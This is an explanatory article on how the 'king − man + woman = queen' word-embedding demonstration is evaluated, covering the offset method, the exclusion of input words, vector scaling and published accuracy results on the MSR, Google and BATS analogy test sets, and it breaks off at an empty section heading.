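# Evaluation artifacts behind the "king − man + woman = queen" demonstration

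## How vector arithmetic is said to turn king into queen

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer program. A training procedure sets the numbers based on the contexts in which the word occurs across a large body of text, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Each list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and vectors can be added and subtracted entry by entry. In the best-known demonstration of word embeddings, a researcher takes the vector for "king", subtracts the vector for "man", adds the vector for "woman", and arrives at the vector for "queen". The example became famous because it suggests that a relation between words, here the one between male and female, corresponds to a fixed step in the space.

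### How training produces the vectors

Skip-gram, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, is a prediction task. For each word in the text, training adjusts that word's vector so that it better predicts the words a few places before and after it. Every word w has an input vector v(w) for when it does the predicting and an output vector u(w) for when it is the word to predict. The probability of finding the context word c near w is

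p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / (sum over all words x of exp(u(x) · v(w)))

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. With hundreds of thousands of words in the vocabulary, that sum is too slow to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, got round it with negative sampling: raise the dot product for two words that do occur together, and lower it for between 2 and 20 pairs whose context word comes from a random draw. "Man" and "woman" occur near many of the same verbs and so have to make many of the same predictions, which pulls their input vectors together.

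In *GloVe* (Global Vectors), Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) instead start from counts of X(i, j), the number of times word j occurs near word i in the whole corpus. They fit the vectors so that the dot product of i's word vector and j's context vector, plus a constant for each word, is close to log X(i, j). To motivate this, they compare "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion words. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about a twelfth as likely, while "water" and "fashion" have ratios close to 1, so the ratios show which words distinguish "ice" from "steam". Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, fitting log counts ties these ratios to the difference between the two word vectors. GloVe is therefore designed to make vector differences meaningful, but this does not by itself establish that the difference for one pair matches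 the difference for another.

### Offsets, angles and the search

The difference between the vectors of a pair, such as woman − man, is the pair's offset: an arrow with a direction and a length. The usual measure for comparing two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (length of v × length of w)

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at a right angle. The lengths drop out.

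An analogy question has the form a : a* :: b : ?, in the notation of Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. For man : woman :: king : ?, the example pair a, a* is "man" and "woman", the starting word b is "king", and the expected answer b* is "queen". If the two offsets were identical, b + a* − a would be exactly b*. In practice the sum falls somewhere between words, so a search has to finish the job. The offset method, which later papers call 3CosAdd, runs as follows:

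1. Compute the target b + a* − a, here king − man + woman.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the target and every word in the vocabulary.
3. Strike out a, a* and b.
4. Return the most similar of the remaining words.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this search is equivalent to maximising a linear combination of three word-to-word similarities, so the score depends on how close individual words are as well as on the offset. Linzen found that without input exclusion, which removes the three input words from the candidates, the search nearly always returns one of them. He grants that a person who understood the question would also rule out "man", "woman" and "king", but objects that building such a rule of thumb into the solver may improve its answers while making them weaker evidence about the geometry of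 the space.

Some papers write the same question as "man : king :: woman : ?". The target (woman + king − man), the excluded words and the expected answer stay the same, but the starting word becomes "woman" and the offset becomes king − man, a step from commoner to royalty. A finding that the answer lies close to the starting word, or that the offset is short, therefore means something different under each ordering.

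### What the 2013 papers reported

The king and queen example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013). They took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, not from skip-gram or GloVe. The network goes through a text in order and predicts each next word, and they trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news with a vocabulary of 82,000. They wrote that king − man + woman gives a vector very close to "queen".

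"Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations" introduced a test of 8,000 questions, now known as the MSR set, after Microsoft Research. Accuracy was 39.6% with the paper's largest vectors, which had 1,600 entries, and 34.7% with 640 entries. Vectors of 640 entries from latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on counts, scored 11.3%. Random guessing would score a small fraction of one percent, so this was a real result. However, all 8,000 questions concern grammatical forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, so the scores don't measure performance on gender pairs such as "king" and "queen", which the paper used as an illustration.

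The original formula picks the best word in the vocabulary and mentions no exception for the input words "king", "man" and "woman". But *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) describes the original formulation as excluding all three.

*Efficient Estimation*, from Google, states in a parenthesis that the search discards the question words. Its introduction also restates the earlier result more strongly, describing the sum as "closest" to "queen" rather than very close. In *Distributed Representations*, Mikolov and colleagues first write that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to "Paris" than to any other word vector, and mention discarding the inputs only in the experiments. Pennington and colleagues describe the search without mentioning exclusion. A reader who takes these sentences at face value will conclude that the results are closer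 to "Paris" than to "France" and closer to "queen" than to "king", which the standard test never checks.

Scores on the new Google test set rose quickly. Recurrent-network vectors with 640 entries scored 9% on the semantic questions and 36% on the grammatical ones, while skip-gram vectors of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 55% and 59%. The best skip-gram model in *Efficient Estimation*, which had 1,000-entry vectors trained on 6 billion words of news, reached 65.6% overall. A year later, GloVe reached 75.0% with 42 billion words of web text. Researchers still use the tests. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new vectors on 2024 data that scored 71.8% on the Google set and 59.4% on the MSR set, compared with 71.7% and 61.4% for the 2014 vectors of the same size.

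*Efficient Estimation* also contains an early hint that the offsets are less regular than the equation implies. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. If every pair in a relation had the same offset, averaging would gain nothing. Their sample answers also include errors, such as the offset from "big" to "bigger" taking "small" to "larger" instead of "smaller". They estimate that the samples would score only about 60% under the test's exact-match rule.

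### The test sets and their averages

| Test set | Questions | Relations | Male–female questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 8,000 | Grammatical forms only | None |
| Google | 19,544 | 14 (5 semantic, 9 grammatical) | 506 |
| BATS | 98,000 | 40, with 50 pairs each | 2,450 |

The Google set's questions combine word pairs from handwritten lists. The 506 male–female questions come from 23 pairs, with each pair serving as the example for every other (23 × 22). Each pair therefore appears in 44 questions, so one badly placed word vector can cause many wrong answers. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected word exactly, so synonyms are marked wrong.

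Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka thought the existing test sets were too narrow, so they built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), described in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016). It has ten relations in each of four groups: inflection (student : students), word formation (able : unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and world knowledge, which includes male–female pairs like actor : actress. BATS accepts any of the reasonable answers when there are several. Gladkova and colleagues count 99,200 questions, while Rogers and colleagues count 98,000, which equals 40 × 50 × 49.

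BATS is much harder than the Google set. The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. The male–female relation, which includes king and queen, was moderately difficult for a count-based model that Gladkova and colleagues tested with seven context window sizes. The model answered at most 25% of those questions correctly, compared with 79% for capitals and their countries.

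Because accuracy varies so much between relations, the way it is averaged matters. Averaging over questions gives each question equal weight, so relations with more questions have more influence. Averaging over relations takes the mean of the accuracies for each relation. In the Google set, the larger of two capital–country relations has 4,524 questions, about nine times as many as the male–female one. Suppose a model answers 90% of the former and 30% of the latter correctly. Its accuracy on the two relations is 84% averaged over questions, but 60% averaged over relations. A model that failed every male–female question in the Google set would lose only 2.6 percentage points of its overall score. *Word Embeddings for the Armenian Language* (2019) gives both averages for a translated version of the test, in which capital–country pairs make up over 70% of the semantic questions. Many papers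 give only the average over questions, which can be high with almost any accuracy on the male–female relation.

### Three claims in one equation

The king and queen example runs together three claims about the vectors, and they can come apart.

The weakest claim is that words for men and words for women lie in different regions of the space, so some boundary separates "man", "king" and "uncle" from "woman", "queen" and "aunt". This separation doesn't determine how any particular word for a man relates to its counterpart.

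The claim that male–female pairs have parallel offsets is bolder. Pennington and colleagues write it as an equation, king − queen = man − woman, which requires the offsets to be equal in length as well as direction. On its GloVe project page, the Stanford NLP Group writes more cautiously that these two differences and brother − sister "might all be roughly equal". The idea of a single gender direction in the space assumes that something like this is true.

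The test counts an answer as correct if adding one pair's offset to another word gives a point nearer to the right word than to any other permitted word. Equal offsets guarantee a correct answer, but the test can also succeed when the offsets aren't parallel, as a made-up two-dimensional example shows. Suppose "man" is at (−1, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (−1, 5) and "queen" at (1, 9). The male and female words occupy separate regions, with the first coordinate negative for male words and positive for female words. The offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are (2, 0) and (2, 4), which point 63 degrees apart. Yet king − man + woman is (1, 5), whose cosine similarity is 0.996 to "queen" and 0.923 to "king". The search therefore returns "queen", even if the input words are allowed as answers.

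A misleadingly high score can arise more easily in real spaces. Linzen points out that if a* − a is short and b* is the nearest neighbour of b, the method can find b* whichever way the offset points, because b itself is excluded from the candidate answers. The method can therefore score highly even when the offsets have little in common.

A failure of the offset method is just as hard to interpret as a success. Rogers and colleagues cite work in which a supervised method, which learns a relation from many example pairs, recovered relations that the offset method had missed. The vectors contained the information, but the offset method did not retrieve it. Letting the search return the input words therefore tests whether the arithmetic lands nearest the expected word, but a poor result doesn't rule out that the two groups of words occupy separate regions. Testing whether the offsets are parallel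 requires measuring the angles between them.

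## What the search returns when the input words are allowed

### The king question

When the input words are allowed as answers, the search for man : woman :: king : ? returns "king". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) gives this as its example of what usually happens, using the GoogleNews vectors. Google made these 300-entry vectors from about 100 billion words of news with word2vec, its program for training skip-gram and similar models. Huber (2019), in a post for the Netherlands eScience Center, adds that "queen" comes second. Neither source gives the cosines.

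Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, gives cosines for a search that left "king" out. His formula covers the whole vocabulary without exception, yet "king" is missing from his ten best answers. "Queen" leads with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the target, followed by "monarch" (0.62), "princess" (0.59), "crown prince" (0.55) and "prince" (0.54). The other five are "kings", "queen consort", "queens", "sultan" and "monarchy", all at 0.51 or 0.52. Church counts only two of the ten as feminine and singular, though he labels "queen consort" masculine, apparently by mistake. All ten relate to royalty, so the sum stays among royal words and moves only weakly towards female ones.

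"Queen" scores clearly higher than the other permitted words. But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which only loosely fits the phrase "very close" that Mikolov and colleagues used about their own, different vectors.

Church's figures also allow a rough estimate of where "king" would have ranked. He lists the similarity of "queen" to "woman" (0.32), to "king" (0.65) and to "man" (0.17). If all word vectors have length one, a word's score is the sum of the first two similarities minus the third, divided by the length of the target vector. For "queen" the score is 0.71 and the numerator is 0.80, so the target's length is about 1.13. Since the similarity of "king" to itself is 1, "king" would score about 0.89 if it were equally similar to "man" and "woman", and 0.80 if its similarity to "man" were higher by 0.1. It would rank below "queen" only if that difference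 exceeded 0.2.

Most people who try the example never see this, because the software excludes the input words from the results. Nissim and colleagues found this rule in the original word2vec program, the popular Python library gensim and the code that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their 2016 study of gender bias, and had to modify all three to run the unconstrained search. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, reports the same rule in every test suite she found. Several papers mention the rule, but Nissim and colleagues doubt that it is common knowledge even among researchers, and Huber says that many of the courses and tutorials he has seen leave it out.

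### Scores on the Google set

One question could be a fluke, so results on whole test sets matter more. Linzen used three skip-gram spaces built from web pages and Wikipedia, which differed only in whether two, five or ten words on either side counted as context. With the input words excluded, their average accuracies on the Google questions were 53%, 60% and 58%. In discussing the five-word space, he reports that when the input words were allowed, the word nearest the target was the starting word b in 93% of cases, a* in 5%, and never a. All other words, including every correct answer, made up the remaining 2% or so.

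The GoogleNews vectors do somewhat better. Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy on the Google set fell from 74% to 21% when they allowed the input words as answers. *Abelian Neural Networks* (Abe, Maehara and Sato, 2021) reports almost the same drop with the same vectors, from 73.59% to 20.64%. The large capital–country relation doesn't explain the drop, since averaging over relations instead of questions gives 71% and 21%.

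Nissim and colleagues also tested 3CosMul, a variant of the offset method that Levy and Goldberg proposed so that one large similarity could not dominate the sum. It multiplies and divides the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, and returns the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

where the small constant prevents division by zero. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 47%. With the rule in place, the two formulas are one percentage point apart, and without it they are 26 points apart. The vectors are the same in both cases, so part of the collapse comes from the way 3CosAdd combines the similarities. An unconstrained 3CosAdd score is therefore no purer a measure of the vectors than a constrained one.

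Schluter ran the test on the published GloVe vectors with 50, 100 and 300 entries. She varied two things: whether the search may return the input words, and whether the program first scales every vector to length one, as test software normally does. Her accuracies on the Google set, in percent, were:

| Entries per vector | Scaled, inputs excluded | Scaled, inputs allowed | Unscaled, inputs excluded | Unscaled, inputs allowed |
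|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24 | 30.43 | 20.58 | 17.96 |
| 100 | 63.19 | 33.47 | 49.92 | 34.44 |
| 300 | 71.85 | 19.42 | 65.32 | 25.94 |

On the MSR set, the accuracy of the 300-dimensional vectors fell from 61.64% to 11.85% when the search could return the input words. When the search wrongly returned an input word, 99% of the time that word was the starting word, which is the expected answer's partner ("king" when the answer should be "queen").

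The table also shows that excluding the input words can change which vectors score best. With the exclusion, longer vectors score higher, and the 300-entry vectors lead by a wide margin. Without it, the 300-entry vectors rank last of the three sets if the vectors are scaled, and second to the 100-entry vectors if they are not. Someone who picked vectors by the standard score would therefore choose the set whose score depends most on the exclusion.

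Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) compared six sets of vectors in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Their results for grammatical inflection in BATS show a similar reversal. Word2vec ranked first when the input words were excluded, at 68.6%, but fell to 9.9% when they were allowed. Numberbatch, which adds information from a hand-built knowledge graph, ranked fifth with the exclusion, at 36.0%, and first without it, at 22.6%. A third set, dict2vec, dropped from 50.3% to 0.1%.

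### Scaling every vector to length one

Schluter also found that scaling all vectors to length one gives the three input vectors equal weight in the sum b + a* − a. Without scaling, a longer input vector has more influence on the sum, even though cosine similarity ignores the length of each candidate word's vector. The original GloVe vectors have average lengths between about 4 and 5.

With the input words excluded, leaving out the scaling lowered every score, by 26 points for 50-entry vectors, 13 for 100-entry vectors and 7 for 300-entry vectors. Schluter concludes that much of the success in analogy tests was misleading and came from scaling the word vectors onto a sphere, which discards any information in their lengths.

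That seems too strong for the 300-entry vectors, where scaling accounts for 7 points and input exclusion for 52. For the 50-entry vectors, scaling matters more than exclusion. Unlike exclusion, scaling doesn't forbid any answer, and it doesn't always help once the inputs are allowed, since the 300-entry vectors do better unscaled. Her result does show that the usual score is computed on a modified set of vectors. An equation such as king − queen = man − woman could hold for the scaled vectors and fail for the originals, or the other way round.

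### Which input word comes back

BATS shows how the effect varies between types of relation. Rogers and colleagues tested GloVe vectors on the full set. Abe and colleagues tested the GoogleNews vectors on only 3,314 questions, because they needed most of the word pairs to train and tune other methods. The table gives accuracy in percent for 3CosAdd.

| Relation type | GloVe, inputs excluded | GloVe, inputs allowed | GoogleNews, inputs excluded | GoogleNews, inputs allowed |
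|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 59.5 | 10.5 | 68.2 | 11.1 |
| Word formation | 8.2 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| Dictionary relations | 10.2 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| World knowledge | 26.3 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| All | 26.1 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 5.3 |

(Rogers and colleagues print the constrained inflection score as 0.59% in their running text, but their appendix gives 59.5%.)

Rogers and colleagues found that, for all four types, the unconstrained search was most likely to return the starting word. For word formation and world knowledge, it sometimes returned a*, in under 30% of cases. It returned the expected answer about as rarely as it returned a. In both sets of vectors, the score drops by the most points on inflection, the type word embeddings are best known for handling well. A plural such as "students" ranks above every other non-input word but seldom above the input "student".

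3CosMul again depends less on the rule. In the same GloVe vectors it scored 26.7% on BATS with exclusion and 15.0% without.

### The defence of the rule

The usual defence of excluding the input words is that a person would rule them out too, and this has some merit. Nissim and colleagues note that an analogy traditionally has four different terms, and that every question in the Google set does. A programmer who only wants correct answers to these questions can therefore exclude the inputs without losing any.

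The size of the effect supports Linzen's objection that building the rule into the solver makes its answers weaker evidence about the geometry. The rule excludes only the three input words from a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands or more, so it would matter little if the sum usually landed nearest the expected answer. It makes a 50-point difference only because the sum so often lands nearest an input word.

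A person can reject "king" because a king isn't a woman, and a method can learn to do something similar from the vectors. LRCos, a supervised method that Rogers and colleagues tested alongside the offset method, uses many example pairs to train a classifier to recognise the kind of word that counts as an answer, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman". It then looks for a word that is close to "king" and belongs to that class. LRCos scored 44.3% on BATS with the input words excluded and 44.7% with them allowed, so the vectors held the information needed to reject the starting word.

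Abe and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small neural network to correct the result of b + a* − a. On their BATS questions, the network scored 17.2% with the input words excluded and 17.1% with them allowed, so the correction almost entirely removed the dependence on exclusion. But the network was less accurate than plain 3CosAdd, which scored 26.1% with the input words excluded.

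Church built a solver that benefits even more from knowing the test. He noticed that every word in the Google set appears in at least two of the four positions, so a program can search 905 words instead of the full vocabulary. The starting word alone determines the answer in 85% of cases and narrows it to at most two words in 99.6%. His solver, which he calls a "cheating" solution, exploits these patterns and scored 98.7%, but that score doesn't measure the quality of word vectors. Excluding the input words is a far milder aid, and it reflects how analogies work in general instead of the quirks of one test, but it also adds knowledge that the arithmetic didn't provide.

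The constrained score is still somewhat informative. Rogers and colleagues also checked whether the expected answer was among the five words nearest the target. For GloVe on BATS, it was in 44.2% of questions with the input words excluded and 43.0% with them allowed. So in many of the questions that the unconstrained search gets wrong, the expected answer ranks just behind the input words. This doesn't show that the offset brought the target near the answer, because the answer may already have been close to the starting word.

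### Questions whose answer is an input word

The defence assumes that the right answer is never one of the input words, but for some questions it is. In snow : white :: sugar : white, an example from Rogers and colleagues, the answer "white" is a*. In apple : apples :: deer : deer, from Abe and colleagues, the answer "deer" is the starting word. In silver : gold :: bronze : silver, suggested by Nissim and colleagues, the answer "silver" is a. A program that excludes the input words can't answer any of these correctly, however good its vectors are.

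Some of these cases arise because a standard word embedding has one vector per spelling. "Split" is both a present and a past tense, so the answer to do : did :: split : ? is "split". "Singapore" is both a country and its capital. In other cases, several words share a property, as snow and sugar do.

The Google set avoids such questions, but BATS does not. Rogers and colleagues list four affected relations: countries and their languages, things and their colours, animals and their young, and animals and their shelters. These questions lower accuracy where a* and b* are most similar. In GloVe, the offset method answered 60.4% of questions correctly when that similarity was between 0.7 and 0.8, but only 10.0% when it was 0.9 or more, the group that contains the questions in which a* and b* are the same word. That group makes up only 0.6% of BATS, so it can't explain the low overall scores.

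Allowing the input words can raise the score on these questions. When Rogers and colleagues allowed them, the share of world knowledge questions for which GloVe had an accepted answer among the ten nearest words rose from 46.9% to 53.0%. Adding candidates can only push the other words down the list, so the gain must come from questions where an input word is an accepted answer.

This may also explain some strange figures from Fournier and colleagues. For world-knowledge relations, four of their six sets of vectors scored higher with the inputs allowed than with them excluded. Word2vec, for example, rose from 19.8% to 20.3% when the inputs were allowed. This is possible only if the gains on questions like snow and sugar outweigh all the losses elsewhere. Abe and colleagues used the same GoogleNews vectors on a smaller set of questions, and their accuracy on this type fell from 7.1% to 2.3%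 when the inputs were allowed. The word2vec figure is therefore weak evidence that the exclusion rule is harmless for world knowledge.

Allowing the input words doesn't make these questions a good test, either. A search that nearly always returns the starting word will correctly answer "deer" to apple : apples :: deer : ?, but it will also wrongly answer "horse" to apple : apples :: horse : ?. Its correct answer for "deer" is therefore no evidence that the vectors capture anything about the plural. The standard software has the opposite problem with man : woman :: doctor : ?, the kind of question that most concerned Nissim and colleagues. It cannot return "doctor", which may well be the right answer.

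## Why the starting word outscores the expected answer

The unconstrained search returns the starting word so often because of how the offset method scores candidates. A few lines of algebra show this effect, assuming that every word vector has length one, as in standard test software.

### The score as a sum of three similarities

For vectors of length one, the cosine similarity of two words is simply their dot product. A candidate word x therefore scores

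cos(x, b + a* − a) = (x · b + x · a* − x · a) / (length of b + a* − a)

The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one comes first. That leaves the form that Levy and Goldberg derived, in which the search returns the word with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

For man : woman :: king : ?, a word scores high if it is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". The cosine similarity of "king" to itself is 1, the highest possible value, so "queen" can outscore it only by making up the difference on the other two terms.

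Levy and Goldberg were concerned that one large similarity can outweigh the other two, a related problem that arises even when the search excludes the input words. In their example, London : England :: Baghdad : ?, the method answers "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". They tested the method with skip-gram vectors and with count-based vectors, which have one entry for each combination of a neighbouring word and its position. In the count-based vectors, "Iraq" is more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is (0.049 against 0.031), since both are countries. But "Mosul" is more similar to "Baghdad" (0.244 against 0.206), and these similarities decide the result because they are much larger. Levy and Goldberg expect the same imbalance with "king", which they describe as more royal than masculine.

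### What the expected answer needs to win

The three-similarity form hides the offsets. Fournier and colleagues rewrote the score to bring them back. Let o_a stand for the offset of the example pair, a* − a, and o_b for the offset b* − b. Since b* equals b + o_b, the expected answer's score, leaving out the common divisor, is

b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term is the within-pair similarity. The second depends on how closely the two offsets agree in direction, and on their lengths. The third doesn't involve b*, so it is the same for every candidate. Fournier and colleagues calculated each term's average for all 40 BATS relations in the GoogleNews vectors. Within-pair similarity was by far the largest. The offset term was positive for every relation but nearly always smaller.

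The same formula gives the starting word's score if b takes the place of b*. The first term becomes 1, the second becomes 0 because there is no distance from b to itself, and the third doesn't change. Subtracting one score from the other shows that b* beats b only if

o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b*

The right-hand side is the starting word's lead over the expected answer, and the left-hand side is how much the offset reduces that lead. Fournier and colleagues also derive this condition, and their averages show that the offset term is usually too small to meet it. If b and b* differ in length, the condition has another term that depends on the difference, but Fournier and colleagues found it small enough to ignore.

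The condition also implies a minimum cosine between the two offsets. This step is arithmetic from their identity, not a result they state. For vectors of length one, the squared length of o_b is 2 × (1 − b · b*), so the starting word's lead is half the squared length of o_b. Dividing both sides of the condition by the lengths of the two offsets gives

cos(o_a, o_b) > (length of o_b) / (2 × length of o_a)

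If the offsets are equally long, b* outscores b only when the cosine between the offsets exceeds 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). If o_a is at most half as long as o_b, b* can't outscore b even when the offsets are parallel.

Among vectors of length one, the word with the highest cosine similarity to the target is also the nearest to it in ordinary distance. The example offset must therefore move the starting word b more than halfway to the expected answer b*, measured along the straight line between them, for the target to be nearer to b* than to b. In the GoogleNews vectors, the average cosine between offsets is below 0.3 for all four BATS types, which is consistent with the starting word usually scoring highest.

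### The king question worked through

The four words in the king question form six pairs, each with its own cosine. Church reports three of these for the GoogleNews vectors, where "queen" has a cosine of 0.65 with "king", 0.32 with "woman" and 0.17 with "man". Search results for the same vectors help to find the other three. In *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, a question to the gensim library's mailing list, Thormeyer (2021) reports a score of 0.712 for "queen" from the library's analogy function, which excludes the input words. Adding and subtracting the vectors by hand and searching the whole vocabulary returned "king" instead, with a score of 0.799.

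Working backwards from these two scores gives a cosine of about 0.77 between "man" and "woman", and makes "king" about 0.10 more similar to "man" than to "woman". The fit is approximate because Church's figures are rounded and the hand calculation used vectors that were not scaled to length one. The two scores don't determine the separate cosines of "king" with "man" and "king" with "woman", but 0.23 and 0.13 can serve as illustrative values because only their difference matters when comparing "king" with "queen".

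The product of the two offsets, (woman − man) · (queen − king), is then

0.32 − 0.13 − 0.17 + 0.23 = 0.25

"King" has a similarity of 1 to itself, while "queen" has a similarity of 0.65 to "king". To tie with "king", "queen" must therefore gain 0.35 more than "king" does from subtracting "man" and adding "woman". It gains only 0.25 more, so "king" scores 0.90 and "queen" scores 0.80. Dividing by the target vector's length lowers these scores to 0.80 and 0.71, in line with Thormeyer's results.

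The offset from "man" to "woman" has a length of 0.68, and the one from "king" to "queen" 0.84. The cosine between them is about 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. Adding woman − man therefore moves "king" about 36% of the way to "queen", and it would have to move more than halfway to end up closer to "queen" than to "king". With these lengths, that requires a cosine above 0.62. If the offsets were equally long, the threshold would be 0.5, which is still above 0.44.

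Church's table allows the same breakdown for other candidates. In the table below, the gain from the offset is o_a · (x − b), and each total also includes the third term of the score, −0.10.

| Candidate | Similarity to "king" | Gain from the offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
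| prince | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| kings | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.59 |

"Queen" ranks above "princess" because it is closer to "king"; the offset adds exactly the same amount to both words' scores. The offset favours female words, and closeness to "king" determines which of them ranks highest. Ranking by closeness alone would have picked "kings".

The result also depends on which pair serves as the example. In king : queen :: man : ?, the two offsets and the cosine between them are the same as before, but the longer offset is now the one added to the starting word. The required cosine drops to about 0.41, and "woman" outscores "man" by 0.96 to 0.94. Rounding could reverse that margin. Still, the unconstrained search can pass one question and fail another with the same two offsets, so it can't be a clean measure of how parallel they are.

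Writing the question as man : king :: woman : ? changes the relevant offsets to king − man and queen − woman, whose cosine is about 0.77 on the illustrative values. The starting word is now "woman", and "queen" outscores it by 0.80 to 0.36. The target vector is the same, so "king" still scores highest in the unconstrained search, but it is now a* rather than the starting word. For these four words, the step from commoner to royalty is much more consistent than the male-to-female step the example is famous for.

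### Two other ways of scoring

Levy and Goldberg compared the offset method with two alternatives. PairDirection ignores proximity and returns the word x with the highest value of

cos(x − b, a* − a)

The PairDirection method looks for the word whose direction from the starting word best matches the direction of the example offset, however far away that word is. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used it for one of the tests in their 2013 paper, which contains the king and queen example. The paper doesn't mention this, but Levy and Goldberg established it by repeating the test and writing to the three researchers.

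The paper that reports the Mosul problem also proposes the other alternative, 3CosMul, to fix it. Multiplying and dividing the similarities is equivalent to adding and subtracting their logarithms, which gives more weight to differences between small values and less to differences between large ones. In the count-based vectors, "Iraq" now scores higher than "Mosul", 0.259 to 0.236.

Levy and Goldberg trained both kinds of vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and excluded the input words throughout. Besides the MSR and Google sets, they used a test from the SemEval 2012 competition, which covers 79 relations. There the program doesn't search the vocabulary. It ranks word pairs from a list, for instance by judging how well wife : ring fits the pattern of king : crown and police : badge. The accuracies, in percent, were:

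| Method | Vectors | MSR | Google | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset method | Skip-gram | 53.98 | 62.70 | 38.49 |
| Offset method | Count-based | 29.04 | 45.05 | 38.54 |
| PairDirection | Skip-gram | 9.26 | 14.51 | 44.77 |
| PairDirection | Count-based | 0.66 | 0.75 | 45.19 |
| 3CosMul | Skip-gram | 59.09 | 66.72 | 38.67 |
| 3CosMul | Count-based | 56.83 | 68.24 | 38.37 |

PairDirection is the best method on SemEval and close to useless on the other two sets. Levy and Goldberg explain that for man : woman :: king : ?, PairDirection is likely to find words for female things that have nothing to do with royalty. The SemEval pairs already consist of related words, so the method mostly has to judge direction. The offsets' directions therefore carry information about the relation, but not enough to pick one word out of a vocabulary of 190,000. In an ordinary analogy test, that choice depends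 in large part on proximity to the starting word.

The offsets may still have something in common despite the low PairDirection scores. Fournier and colleagues point out that some other word may happen to lie in a better-matching direction than the expected answer, b*. This leaves open how similar two offsets must be to count as encoding a relation.

3CosMul brings the count-based vectors level with skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the regularities are already present in the co-occurrence counts and that neural training preserves them. 3CosMul improves skip-gram much less, by 4 to 5 percentage points in this comparison. Linzen found an average gain of 3 points for his skip-gram vectors.

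The worked example suggests why 3CosMul also loses less accuracy when the input words are allowed as answers. With the six cosines above, "queen" scores 1.22 and "king" only 0.56. However, the formula doesn't handle negative similarities well, so for skip-gram vectors Levy and Goldberg say they first convert each cosine c to (c + 1)/2. This shrinks the ratios between the values and removes much of the benefit. "Queen" then beats "king" by only 0.93 to 0.92, which is within rounding error. But their published skip-gram scores for the Mosul example match the unconverted cosines. With the conversion, "Mosul" would still win, by 0.87 to 0.83.

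Even a clear win for "queen" under 3CosMul would be weak evidence for the equation. The method never computes king − man + woman, as Rogers and colleagues note, so it can return "queen" even when that point is nowhere near "queen". Using 3CosMul also changes neither the vectors nor the 64-degree angle between the two offsets.

### Too easy with the rule, too strict without it

When the search excludes the input words, including the starting word b, b* only has to outscore the words that remain. Linzen pointed out that a near neighbour of b can do this without any help from the offset. Suppose that b* has a similarity of 0.80 to b, that every other permitted word has a similarity of at most 0.60, and that the two offsets are at a right angle. The offset then adds nothing to the score of b*, but b* still ranks first unless the offset raises another word's score by more than 0.20.

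The king example is less severe. Without any gain from the offset, "queen" would total 0.55 and rank below "monarch". It needs a gain of more than 0.15 to overtake "monarch", which requires a cosine of about 0.26 between the two offsets if their lengths and the other words stay the same. Overtaking "king" requires a cosine of 0.62. The actual cosine is 0.44, so "queen" comes first in the standard test and second in the unconstrained search.

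The unconstrained search has the opposite fault: it counts two offsets with a cosine of 0.44 (an angle of 64 degrees) as a failure, even though they have a good deal in common. In a space with 300 dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost always close to a right angle, and about two thirds of such pairs have a cosine between −0.06 and 0.06.

Random directions are too lenient a baseline, because the offsets from any group of similar words to another group tend to point roughly the same way. A fairer comparison is with mismatched pairs from the same relation. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) summarises earlier measurements showing that offsets within a relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than those of mismatched pairs. Fournier and Dunbar think shared direction plays only a small role in success on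 the standard test. A relation can therefore have a real common direction and still fail nearly every unconstrained question, because the search requires that direction to make up most of the difference between the two words.

### Short offsets or badly aligned ones

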